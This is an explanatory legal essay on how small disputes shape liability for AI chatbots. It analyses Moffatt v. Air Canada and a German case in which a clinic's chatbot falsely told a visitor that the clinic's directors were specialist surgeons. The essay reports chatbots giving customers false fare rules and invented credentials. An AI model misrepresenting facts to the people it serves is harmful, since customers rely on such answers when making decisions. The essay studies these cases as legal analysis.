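# How low-stakes disputes shape early norms for the accountability of AI systems

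## What counts as a low-stakes dispute, and when a small ruling becomes a standard

Accountability for AI systems concerns who is legally responsible when a system gives false information or causes harm. Few statutes settle this directly. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets duties for companies that build and use AI systems but does not specify who must compensate a person misled by one. Modest bodies such as small claims tribunals, complaint bodies, consumer regulators and traffic police have often had to decide these disputes, and the sums were often small. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 because its website chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds.

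An order of that size binds almost nobody, but it can still have influence if other tribunals, companies and lawmakers take it as a guide. Evidence is needed to establish whether they have.

### Stakes and speed

A dispute is low-stakes when the money claimed, the penalty or the correction sought is small for the parties, whatever the rank of the body that decides it. A fast venue is a body or procedure built for quick decisions. Examples are an online small claims tribunal, a complaints ombudsman, an interim injunction (a court order that holds until a full trial) and a consent order (a regulator's order that the company has agreed to).

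Small claims usually go to quick tribunals, but low stakes do not guarantee a quick ruling. In a German dispute over a cosmetic clinic's chatbot, the only money at issue was €260 in costs, yet a higher regional court, which normally hears appeals, took the case at first instance and gave its judgment 13 months after the first warning letter. High-stakes disputes can also produce quick rulings, as when a judge orders a product off the market before any trial.

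| | Fast venue | Ordinary court case or full investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Air Canada chatbot ruling; injunction over Google's AI search summaries; US consent orders over exaggerated AI claims; complaints to ombudsmen; traffic tickets for driverless cars | German clinic case; Chinese ruling that excused a chatbot's maker; complaints to data protection authorities |
| High stakes | An interim injunction that takes a whole product off the market | A lawsuit over a death or serious injury |

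Some of these placements are debatable. The publishers who sought the injunction against Google asked for no damages, but the summaries had linked them to fraud, which is serious for a business that sells subscriptions. Consent orders range from a promise without any payment to payments that would hurt a small firm. Penalties for fabricated citations, or references to court decisions that do not exist, fit neither column because judges impose them during whatever case is before them.

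### How the venues work

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, formed in 2016, handles most civil claims in the province up to C$5,000. The Government of British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* outlines four stages: free legal information online, negotiation between the parties, help from a case manager and, if those fail, a decision by a tribunal member. The tribunal does not hear defamation claims, according to the Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Claims up to $5,000*, so someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal would have to sue elsewhere.

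The Civil Resolution Tribunal's procedure is cheap. Its *Fees* page lists C$75 to file a claim of up to C$3,000 online, C$125 for a larger one and C$50 more for a decision, with waivers for people on low incomes. The loser may have to repay those fees, but has to pay the winner's legal bill only in extraordinary cases, according to Clicklaw's legal information page *Civil Resolution Tribunal Fees*. Most parties have no legal bill because the default in small claims is to appear without a lawyer, as the law firm AHBL's *CRT 101* explains. *Case study on British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022), from HiiL, a justice research institute in The Hague, reported a median of 57 days to resolve a small claim and a caseload of about 5,000 a year.

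A tribunal member may accept evidence that a court would exclude and may decide on written submissions alone. The claimant must show that their account is more likely true than not. If a party withholds relevant evidence without a good explanation, the member may assume that it would have hurt that party's case. The member can order a payment, or order someone to do or stop doing something, within the limits of the tribunal's statute. The order binds the parties, and once a party files it with the Provincial Court, it has the force of a court judgment.

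A consumer association, by contrast, can sue for an injunction even if no customer has lost anything. In Germany an association on an official register may ask a court to stop a business practice that breaks a consumer protection statute. A Bavarian court held, in a case about very large online platforms, that an association may do so even where a public regulator supervises the same company (OLG Bamberg, *Zugänglichkeit von De-Personalisierungsoptionen und Meldeverfahren auf sehr großen Online-Plattformen*, 2026). The association first sends a warning letter demanding a flat sum for its costs and a signed promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the conduct. If the company refuses, the association sues, and since October 2023 such suits have gone straight to a higher regional court. That rule explains the odd position of the clinic case, which was brought by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the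 consumer association of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia.

In such a suit, the association proves the practice itself, for example with a record of what a chatbot answered. The loser pays the costs. The court can forbid the conduct and threaten a fine of up to €250,000, or detention of the managers, for each culpable breach. Fixing the system is usually no defence, because German courts presume that a violation will recur until the company signs the promise. The injunction binds only the company sued, but it protects every consumer who deals with that company.

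An affected person or business can also ask a German court for an interim injunction. The applicant must show an underlying right and a reason for urgency. According to Willkie's *Introduction to German Civil Procedure 5* (2023), a law firm's guide for foreign lawyers, the ordinary rules are relaxed so that affidavits, including the applicant's own, count as evidence and the judge need only find the facts more probable than not. That standard is enough for a final ruling in British Columbia, but the judge in a regular German trial must be fully convinced. A German judge may issue the order without hearing the defendant, although the Federal Constitutional Court has discouraged the practice. The court in the Google case held a hearing and still gave judgment less than four months after the publishers' first letter.

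Applicants before a regional court need a lawyer. If the order is later set aside, the applicant must compensate the other side for the damage its enforcement caused, even if the applicant was not at fault, as Chambers' *Litigation 2026* (2026) explains. The court usually orders a party to stop doing something. Provisional measures bind the parties for the time being but do not usually satisfy the claim itself, a feature that is close to a definition of such measures, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *Securing assets during a claim in EU countries*. Judges in these proceedings do not refer legal questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, so a new point of European law can remain unresolved after the order is issued.

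An ombudsman is an official or private body that investigates complaints, normally for free and after the complainant has already complained to the company or agency. The evidence tends to be letters, screenshots and account records, and the ombudsman's staff gather much of it themselves. Many ombudsmen can only recommend an apology, a correction or a payment, but a decision by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service binds the firm if the customer accepts it. A data protection authority also takes complaints from individuals for free, but it is a regulator and can order corrections and impose fines.

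Only a regulator can start the process that ends in a consent order. At the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims, staff investigate, and the commissioners need "reason to believe" that a company broke the law before they issue a complaint. The company may then agree to terms, usually without admitting fault, which saves it the cost of a trial and spares the agency the risk of losing one. The terms can include payments, bans on particular claims and years of record-keeping, and the company can face civil penalties if it later breaches the order. The order binds only that company, and the facts in the complaint remain allegations because no judge has tested the evidence. Other companies learn how the agency interprets the law, but a court might interpret it differently.

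### Whose act it was, and whether anyone was at fault

An AI system usually involves more than one company. The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer offers it to the public or uses it in its own work. An airline that uses a purchased chatbot is a deployer. Google is both, because it builds its own search summaries and shows them to users. The AI Act's related term, "provider", covers a company that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name, so a business that orders a chatbot from an outside firm can also count as a provider.

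Attribution means legally treating an AI system's output or act as that of a particular person or company. A court can regard a chatbot as a tool, like a web page or a price calculator, which makes its output the deployer's own statement. It can also borrow the rules that make employers responsible for their staff, or regard the output as other people's material that the company only passes on. The choice affects when the company becomes responsible. In the Google case, the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) summarised the German rule for ordinary search results as requiring an operator to act only after a specific notice of an obvious violation. A company is responsible for its own statements even without such a notice.

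Once a court has attributed a statement to a company, it may still have to decide whether the company was careless. Under the Canadian law of negligent misrepresentation a claimant must prove five things:

- the other party owed them a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently, which for a business means without reasonable care to ensure accuracy;
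- the claimant reasonably relied on the statement;
- the reliance caused a loss.

Reasonable reliance is trust that the law regards as justified in the circumstances. A clear disclaimer, meaning a notice or contract term that AI output may be wrong or that the company is not responsible for it, gives a reader less reason to trust the answer. So does public knowledge of hallucination, the tendency of generative AI systems to present false output as fact.

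A German court can forbid a false statement even if the company took every precaution, and LG München I applied that rule to Google. The rule does not require fault because an injunction stops future conduct. A German claimant who wants damages must usually prove intent or negligence. The main exception is product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe compensation for injuries from a defective product without proof of carelessness. A holding from an injunction case therefore needs further argument before it can apply to a claim for damages, even when the chatbot and the false answer are identical.

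### Binding and persuasive precedent

Later decision-makers must follow a binding precedent, but may follow a persuasive one if they find it convincing. In common law systems such as Canada's, the rulings of higher courts bind lower ones, while those of a small claims tribunal bind only the parties. In a condominium dispute, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal described the tribunal's earlier decisions as "not binding" but persuasive. Under the province's statute, a judge may remove a claim from the tribunal if the issue is important enough for a court to establish a precedent, as the Provincial Court of British Columbia explains.

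Precedent is mostly not formally binding in German courts, but lower courts tend to follow the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court. The clinic case could reach that court because the Hamm court allowed an appeal. *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), by the law firm CMS, recorded the judgment as not final in June 2026.

Higher courts can also review small claims decisions. In *Zysman v. Sims*, a cat-sitter petitioned a British Columbia court to review a tribunal ruling about a month's house-sitting. But such petitions cost far more than most small claims are worth, and a large company with C$812 at stake has little reason to bring one. If the losing side doesn't appeal, that is therefore weak evidence that the ruling was right or that they accepted it.

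### Four tests for a de facto standard

A de facto standard is a rule that decision-makers and businesses follow although no statute or binding precedent requires it. The cases in the following sections face four tests of whether a rule has reached that point:

1. Repetition: decision-makers whom the earlier ruling does not bind apply the same rule.
2. Voluntary compliance: companies follow the rule with no order against them.
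3. Copying: contracts, insurance policies or official guidance adopt the rule.
4. Legislation: a legislature writes the rule into a statute, or replaces it with another.

Repeated outcomes are the easiest sign of a new standard to observe, but also the easiest to overrate, because two tribunals may reach the same result by applying an old rule about misleading advertising, without either having heard of the other. A citation is better evidence, especially when the decision-maker relies on it for the result. But courts also cite rulings to distinguish or reject them, and those citations count against the rule.

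Voluntary compliance is harder to establish because companies rarely explain why they changed a chatbot. A firm that adds a disclaimer may be responding to a ruling, bad publicity or its own engineers. A company that acts on a warning letter is not yet under an order but faces a possible lawsuit, so its conduct is weaker evidence about the wider market than that of a competitor nobody has threatened.

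Copying a small ruling leaves written evidence in contracts, insurance policies and official guidance. A contract clause that makes a software supplier reimburse its customer for false chatbot answers shows that both firms expect the customer to be liable first. An insurer that excludes such losses has made a similar prediction. Official guidance carries more weight when the agency that wrote it also brings cases.

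A statute that adopts the rule confirms it, but the rule is then no longer a de facto standard because companies must obey it as law. If a statute replaces the rule instead, the rule was provisional, though it may have governed people's conduct for years. If the legislature had drafted its text before the ruling, a resemblance between the two does not prove that the ruling influenced the statute.

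## The Air Canada chatbot ruling

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the airline's bereavement rate, a reduced fare for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Moffatt asked the site's support chatbot about these fares. According to its answer, which Moffatt saved in a screenshot, passengers who "need to travel immediately or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

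The chatbot's answer was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in its message linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out requests made after the trip. Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the flight out and, five days later, C$845.38 for the flight home. Moffatt had also spoken to an Air Canada employee by telephone on the first day and reported hearing that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. No evidence showed whether they discussed applying after the trip.

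Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17, a day before flying home, and was still emailing the airline in February 2023. Moffatt sent the screenshot on February 5. Three days later, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a C$200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, which Moffatt said they had not accepted.

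Moffatt claimed C$880 at the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on February 14, 2024, from written submissions and without a hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline.

### The five elements

Rivers supplied the term "negligent misrepresentation", which Moffatt had never used, and took its five elements from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada case about a misleading job interview. Rivers's findings on all five take up about a page.

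Rivers dealt with the duty of care in one sentence, finding that the commercial relationship between Air Canada as a service provider and Moffatt as a consumer was enough to establish it. After the February email, there was little dispute that the statement was untrue or misleading, and Rivers made no separate finding on it.

Rivers found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", noting that the airline had not explained why its webpage deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. These points concern what could be expected of a customer, whereas a negligence finding would normally examine the company's conduct, such as who wrote the chatbot's answers and whether anyone had compared them with the fare rules. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regretted the lack of information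 about why the tribunal found the airline negligent. Sookman suggested that Air Canada might have explained how it had trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was inaccurate without being careless. The airline did neither. Moffatt had the burden of proof, but in practice the wrong answer and the airline's lack of explanation were enough to meet it.

Rivers then accepted that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot and that doing so was reasonable, because a customer has no reason to know that one section of a company's website is accurate and another is not. Air Canada had argued that the correct information was available on the linked page, but the link did not change this finding, because the airline had given the same customer both pieces of information.

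On the last element, loss, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, and thought Moffatt's conduct was consistent with that, since Moffatt had asked about the fares beforehand and pursued the refund diligently. This finding fits awkwardly with the award. Damages for misrepresentation should put people where they would have been without the false statement, and on Rivers's finding Moffatt would not have flown and would have kept the price of both tickets. Rivers instead awarded the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare, which comes close to treating the chatbot's promise as true.

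A simpler way to reach the same figure is to note that, with correct information, Moffatt could have asked for the bereavement fare before flying. In a message to an email list of private law scholars, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Enman-Beech (2024) wrote that the chatbot induced Moffatt to buy the tickets without applying first, which cost them the difference in fare.

### The "separate legal entity" defence

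The most quoted passage of the decision concerns attribution. According to Rivers, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

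The idea that the chatbot was a separate entity was therefore Rivers's reading of an argument that the airline never developed. The decision does not quote Air Canada claiming that its chatbot was a legal person. Many retellings leave out Rivers's qualifier, "in effect". Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, described it as strange that the airline "endeavored to argue" the point. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, also attributes the argument to the airline.

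The Air Canada employee who wrote the submissions may have been making a more ordinary argument, only that a chatbot, like a check-in clerk, cannot change the fare rules by getting them wrong. The airline's *Domestic Tariff* (2024), its published terms for carrying passengers, includes a rule last revised in June 2020 that no "agent, servant or representative" of the airline has authority to change or waive the terms. Rivers's summary has the same three nouns in the same order. This reading is an inference from the wording, and lawyers have made other guesses. Meghan Higgins, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks*, thought the airline was drawing on the rules about employers' responsibility for their staff. Barry Allan of the University of Otago wondered whether it had in mind defamation rulings that excused Google for automated search results.

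None of these versions would obviously have helped the airline. An employer is normally liable for careless statements its staff make to customers in the course of their work. Matthew Hoyle, a barrister to whom Enman-Beech was replying, argued that Air Canada would be liable even if the chatbot were a separate person, because putting it on its website gave it apparent authority to answer customers' questions. Enman-Beech suggested that a company that disclaims all responsibility for its chatbot's statements seems to imply that it does not believe them, and that showing customers statements it does not believe is closer to fraud than to carelessness.

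Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He did not need a theory of what a chatbot is to reach this conclusion.

### The damages, line by line

Moffatt's own calculation was simple: the two tickets had cost C$1,640.36, two bereavement fares at C$380 would have cost C$760, and the difference was C$880.36. Rivers accepted the C$380. Air Canada was best placed to know its own bereavement fares and had filed no evidence of them, so Rivers held its silence against it. But Rivers took the C$380 to be the fare before taxes and airport charges, because the original tickets had listed those separately. These are the figures from the decision, in Canadian dollars:

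| | Flight out, as paid | Flight out, bereavement | Flight home, as paid | Flight home, bereavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base fare | 695.00 | 380.00 | 681.00 | 380.00 |
| Fixed charges | 62.12 | 62.12 | 67.12 | 67.12 |
| Sales tax | 37.86 | 22.11 | 97.26 | 58.13 |
| Correct sum | 794.98 | 464.23 | 845.38 | 505.25 |
| Sum in the decision | 794.98 | **474.23** | 845.38 | 505.25 |

One column is C$10 too high. In a second error, Rivers added up what Moffatt had paid and got C$1,630.36, although the two tickets come to C$1,640.36. Rivers also changed Moffatt's figure of C$880.36, which was correct, to C$870.36.

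Rivers subtracted C$979.48 from C$1,630.36 and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Both starting figures were wrong, and both mistakes favoured the airline. The correct figures were C$969.48 and C$1,640.36, which leave C$670.88. Adding C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the order to C$812.02. Interest on the correct damages would have been about a dollar higher. Rivers refused to deduct the C$200 coupon because Air Canada had not shown that Moffatt accepted it.

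The tribunal could easily have corrected this error. Its statute, as published by the Government of British Columbia, allows it to correct "an arithmetical error made in a computation" on its own initiative or at a party's request. When it amends a decision, it marks the change on the first page. It amended *Mugridge v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (Wake, 2024), a dispute about a missed connection, after one day, and the amended version carries both dates and the heading "Amended reasons for decision". The copy of the Moffatt decision on the tribunal's website in September 2025 had a single date and no such heading. In October 2026, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) still gave the award as C$650.88.

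The case illustrates a weakness of quick decisions on paper, though courts make arithmetical errors too, and one error doesn't show how often this tribunal makes them. Rivers worked alone from documents, and there was no hearing at which either side could question a figure before it became final. Afterwards, only Moffatt had a reason to ask for a correction, which was worth about C$21. The judgment call about taxes and charges, which neither side argued at a hearing, reduced the correct award by C$209.48, about ten times as much.

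### What the tribunal did not decide

Air Canada relied on its tariff but did not file the relevant part. Rivers found the contractual defence unproven, calling the airline a sophisticated litigant that should know it must produce a contract to rely on it. The ruling therefore does not establish that a tariff, or any other contract term, would have failed as a defence. The tribunal also had no disclaimer to assess. Companies commonly have website terms disclaiming liability for wrong answers, but Sookman noted that Air Canada did not appear to rely on any.

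Rivers also observed that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and defined a chatbot generally as an automated system that responds to a user's input. In *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, an airline spokesperson later said that the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI capabilities became available. The dates are consistent with this, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, nineteen days after Moffatt's conversation, and most generative customer service bots came later.

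Much of the commentary nevertheless treats the case as one about generative AI. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), a computer science paper, discusses it under the heading of hallucinations. The paper concedes that no technical details are available, but classes the chatbot as a system that retrieves documents and generates an answer from them, because the reply included a supporting link. A scripted chatbot can also include a link. If Air Canada's was scripted, a person probably wrote the wrong sentence or failed to update it, and the error was not a hallucination.

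After learning of the spokesperson's statement, Sookman added a note that, if the statement was accurate, the decision affirms longstanding law on programmed computers and offers no insight into liability for AI chatbots. That goes too far on whether a chatbot's statements can be attributed to the company. Rivers held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its website, and this is equally true of a generative chatbot. Sookman's point is much stronger on negligence, where what a careful company should have done to check a system's answers depends on how the system produces them.

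The tribunal also did not have to consider the chatbot's developer. If an outside company supplied the chatbot, nobody named that company or asked what it owed Moffatt.

### If the facts had been different

If Air Canada had filed its tariff, it would have confirmed that the chatbot's answer was false, which would have helped Moffatt prove the second element of the claim. Under a tariff rule unchanged since 2018, the airline must sell bereavement tickets directly and before travel. The airline would have wanted the tariff for a defence in contract, outside the five elements, and perhaps also to argue that no one should rely on a chatbot over published fare rules. The tariff's clause about agents and servants would be a defence to a claim that the chatbot had changed the contract, but Moffatt's claim was for a loss caused by careless information. The tariff's general limit on liability also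 makes an exception for damage caused by the airline's negligence, though that version of the rule dates from March 2023 and the wording may have been different when Moffatt flew.

The fine print also may not bind a passenger at all. Enman-Beech suggested that a tariff rule contradicting the chatbot's express statement might not be part of the contract, and cited *Tilden Rent-A-Car v. Clendenning*, a Canadian case about harsh terms that a customer had signed without reading.

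A warning beside the chatbot's answer would mainly have affected whether Moffatt's reliance was reasonable. Rivers's finding depended on the customer having no reason to trust one part of the site less than another, and a notice such as "check the fare rules before you book" would provide one. The warning's placement and wording would matter, because a grieving traveller would learn very little from a general sentence in the website's terms, while the answer Moffatt received was specific, with a deadline and a form. A company could also cite a clear warning as evidence of care, which is the third element. Hoyle thought that in England a term letting a business tell consumers untruths with impunity would probably be unfair under the Consumer Rights Act 2015.

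A more suspicious user would have found it harder to show reasonable reliance. In the National Magazine article, Sookman asked whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system when you know that such systems can be unreliable. Moffatt asked his question before most people had used a generative chatbot, and Rivers did not have to consider what the public knew about them. A passenger who had clicked the link and read the contrary rule before booking would have had an even harder case, since phoning the airline was an obvious next step. Someone who consulted the chatbot only after flying could not have relied on it when buying the ticket.

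The tariff offers bereavement fares subject to availability, so it would be doubtful that the passenger lost money if the airline could show that no such fare was available on those flights. But a passenger who would have flown at any price could still have lost money by not requesting the reduced fare in advance.

Evidence about testing would be relevant to negligence and could have reversed the result. With a scripted chatbot, the company can compare each stored answer with its policy, so a plain contradiction is hard to excuse. A generative system can produce an answer that nobody has seen before. The company deploying it might show that it tested the system on hundreds of fare questions, monitored the answers and corrected errors promptly. A tribunal could then attribute the false statement to the company but dismiss the claim because the company had taken reasonable care. Rivers did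 not say how much testing would be enough.

Finally, Air Canada could have blamed a supplier. Bridges (2024) considered this possibility for the law firm Lenczner Slaght in *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?*. The airline would bring the chatbot's developer into the case and ask it to cover any award, and the passenger would presumably then sue the developer too. The first element would be harder to prove against the developer, because the passenger has no contract with it and Ontario courts had not decided whether a developer owes a duty of care to its customers' customers. The developer would reply that the airline had trained the chatbot badly. Both companies would need technical evidence about the training and how the system processed it. Few companies would pay for that in a dispute over C$880, and Bridges saw no settled way to present or authenticate such evidence.

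### Thin reasons, expected result

Lawyers criticised the decision within days. In an email thread, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision in which "the problem is only rather superficially analyzed", but expected it to be the first of many. The National Magazine article concluded that when the rules on AI and corporate liability are finally written, "they probably won't be written in small claims court".

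The ruling is thin partly because of the venue. Daly (2024) pointed out in the same thread that the tribunal's default rule against lawyers would explain why a large airline sent an employee, possibly one without legal training. Bridges wondered whether the parties would have contested some issues with more evidence if the stakes had been higher. A tribunal member can only weigh what the parties submit, and Air Canada submitted an unsupported assertion, a contract defence without the contract, and a standard form denying "each and every" allegation.

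Defenders of the result answer that it needed little analysis. According to the University of Ottawa's notice for journalists, *Air Canada chatbot court case*, law professors Marina Pavlovic and Florian Martin-Bariteau had argued in a book chapter that whoever is behind an AI agent is responsible when it goes rogue, so the decision was expected. Kelvin Low, another contributor to the email thread, wrote that the attribution passage "must be correct", and that a business may use any technology it likes to make statements but should expect to be liable if they are false.

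Older cases support holding companies responsible for what their automated systems do. Sookman cited a US appeals court that in 1972 held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal made by its computer. He also cited a British Columbia judge who wrote that "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question." A Hong Kong court later adopted the judge's reasoning, which came in part from Sookman's textbook.

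The ruling's defenders and critics mostly address different elements of it. The defenders are right about attribution, because Rivers applied a rule that courts had used for decades, and a longer judgment would probably have reached the same result. But the reasons on negligence are too thin to guide a company on what care it must take, as the critics argue. If any competent decision-maker would have held the airline responsible, as the defenders' argument implies, this ruling may not have influenced later ones that held the same.

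The ruling provided a short, quotable application of the old rule to a chatbot, and it attracted a lot of attention for a C$812 order. Bridges noted that it made international news within a week. The following year, the *UBC Law Review* published a comment on it, *Lying Chatbot Makes Airline Liable* (St-Hilaire, 2025). In October 2026, Durman and colleagues recommended the ruling to South African companies as instructive though not binding.

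Air Canada said it would comply with the order, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. By December 2025, the airline's *Bereavement travel* web page ruled out refunds for completed trips in its opening paragraph and told customers to request the fare by telephone.

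## A German clinic's chatbot and a consumer association's lawsuit

Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen that sells beauty treatments such as Botox injections, argued in detail that it was not responsible for its chatbot, an argument Air Canada had made but never developed. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued the company. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of Aesthetify's defences and forbade it to repeat what its chatbot had told a visitor about its doctors (case 4 UKl 3/25).

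### Three questions and a bill for €260

Aesthetify's managing directors are two doctors known as "Dr. Rick" and "Dr. Nick", who star in their own reality show, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Neither is a *Facharzt*, a doctor who has completed recognised specialist training and passed an examination. The chatbot on the company's website answered questions and offered to book appointments.

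On April 3, 2025, a visitor asked the chatbot whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes and said they had the necessary expertise and experience. The visitor then asked which specialist title they held, and the chatbot called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. Finally, the visitor asked whether they were specialists, and it replied that they were specialists in aesthetic treatments. Each answer ended with an offer of an appointment. Only the first of these titles exists, under names that vary slightly between regional medical chambers, and neither director had trained for it.

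The association sent its warning letter on April 10, asking for €260 and the usual signed undertaking not to repeat the statements. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off immediately. It later had a prompt added instructing the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt", and a filter added to remove that word from its answers. On April 23 the company admitted that the statements were false and called them a regrettable technical oversight. It neither signed nor paid, and the association sued after a second deadline passed on May 12.

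Aesthetify could therefore have ended the dispute by paying €260 and signing the undertaking. Signing could have cost it much more later, because each breach could have triggered a penalty. Under German law, a company that has signed such an undertaking is also responsible for its contractors' carelessness, whereas a court can fine it for breaching an injunction only if the company itself was at fault. That may have been a reason to prefer a judgment, since nobody can promise what a chatbot will say next, but the company's reason for not signing is unknown.

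The court ordered Aesthetify to stop using the three titles for its directors and to pay the €260 with interest and the costs of the case. It threatened the usual maximum penalties, a fine of €250,000 per breach or six months' detention of the directors. OLG Bamberg (2025) threatened the same fine in a dispute over contract terms in which the claimed costs were €243.51. The company was the only defendant, although DLA Piper's headline describes the doctors themselves as liable. The directors would face detention only if the company broke the order.

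If the chatbot used one of the titles again despite its filter, a court considering a fine would have to decide whether the company had done enough to prevent that.

### A repeat opponent

The association had already sued Aesthetify over before-and-after pictures of its treatments. The Hamm court decided that case in August 2024 and the Federal Court of Justice followed in July 2025, according to an opinion by the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026). The Federal Court ruled that companies may not use such pictures to advertise injections that reshape the nose or chin, as the consumer association's lawyers announced in BRANDI's *Vorher-Nachher-Bilder bei medizinischen Beauty-Eingriffen unzulässig* (2025). A constitutional complaint was still pending in June 2026.

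The association sent its letter about the chatbot while the earlier case was before the Federal Court. An association can watch a company for years and act on a few screenshots, whereas a patient who received the same false answers would have had little reason to sue unless a treatment went wrong.

A consumer association can sue only where a consumer protection statute applies. In September 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Brandenburg held that the ban on discrimination in private contracts is not such a statute, and that consumer associations therefore cannot sue to enforce it (Beckmann, 2026). On that view, an association could sue to stop a chatbot from giving false information about a doctor's training, but could not sue in the same way over one that turned customers away because of their ethnic origin.

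### Why the answers were the company's own conduct

German unfair competition law forbids misleading commercial acts. A commercial act is a person's or company's conduct that is directly connected with selling goods or services. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers were not its conduct, because the system calculated probable answers autonomously and no human had decided on any of them.

In response, the Hamm court cited a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice on an online service that assembled contracts from customers' answers to a series of questions. The Federal Court had treated the documents as the work of the company behind the software, even though no employee was involved in producing any particular one. The company still won that case, because the service did not count as unlicensed legal advice. The Hamm court regarded the chatbot as the same kind of technical tool.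 People at Aesthetify had decided to put it on the website and how to configure it, and they could instruct it how to respond, even though no person decided the individual answers.

The judges acknowledged that the generator had used passages written by people, and that the chatbot perhaps had not. They said this did not matter because both systems handled each request without human help, and because the chatbot also drew on material supplied to it. The second reason is weak, since nobody had supplied the false titles. The generator's operator could in principle have read every passage before a customer saw it, whereas Aesthetify could not have read its chatbot's answers in advance. The comparison therefore supports attributing the output to the operator well, but does little to show that the operator could have known what the output would be.

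The court did not need that claim to attribute the chatbot's statements to the clinic. It adopted a principle from German legal commentaries that a system's statements are its operator's commercial acts because the operator has sufficient influence over the system and sets it in motion. The judges based this on German and European law and did not rely on the Air Canada ruling. DLA Piper describes the two decisions as signs of an "emerging common law of chatbots", but they are better evidence that two legal systems already had rules leading to the same result.

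Aesthetify also argued that nobody could tell whether the error came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination of these. The court accepted that outsiders could not follow the chatbot's workings but found this legally irrelevant because the company had chosen to use it. The opposite rule would have given companies more protection the less they understood their systems.

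The company next argued that its texts were correct. It said the chatbot had been trained only on its own web pages and lists of common questions, stored in a vector database, from which software retrieves passages by similarity of meaning. The association did not dispute that these texts contained nothing false about the directors' titles, but the defence still failed. In a contribution to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), Marian Klingebiel of the law firm UNVERZAGT concluded that a company is responsible for false statements even if its chatbot was trained exclusively on accurate data. Aesthetify's website had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the clinic, some of whom had since left, and a language model could have attached those titles to the directors. This is a guess, because the court made no finding on what caused the false answer.

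Aesthetify said an outside firm, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot, but that did not help its case either. Under the Unfair Competition Act, a business is responsible for violations by its employees and agents, including contractors of this kind, so the association did not have to find out which firm had made the mistake. Whether Aesthetify could recover its losses from Curia would depend on the contract between them.

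California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, as DLA Piper explains. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability. In June 2026 the firm knew of no US decision on facts like Aesthetify's.

### What the clinic should have foreseen

Aesthetify argued that a careful business would have had no reason to expect the false answers. German courts consider what a business should have expected when it gives other people an opportunity to break the law. An online marketplace, for instance, must take reasonable precautions against unlawful offers by its sellers. The Hamm court held that this duty was irrelevant because a chatbot is not a third party, so the only violation was Aesthetify's own.

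The company also cited a 2013 ruling on Google's autocomplete function, which suggests search terms as a user types. The Federal Court of Justice had held that the operator was liable only if it had breached a duty to check. The Hamm judges replied that the ruling concerned liability for merely contributing to an infringement, which German courts no longer apply to unfair competition of this kind. The distinction between a company's own statements and other people's material was also central to the Munich case about Google's AI search summaries.

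The Hamm court also found that Aesthetify would lose even if it were right about the law. The judges reasoned that people considering a cosmetic procedure care about specialist titles, partly because the media have reported on botched operations for years. Aesthetify knew this, since it had advertised the titles of its other doctors, which it denied in July 2025 and admitted eight days before the hearing. Businesses in health care must also meet especially strict standards. A conscientious company, or its contractor, would therefore have expected someone to ask the chatbot about the directors' titles and realised that it might hallucinate the answer. Aesthetify could easily have prevented this and should have done so before the launch.

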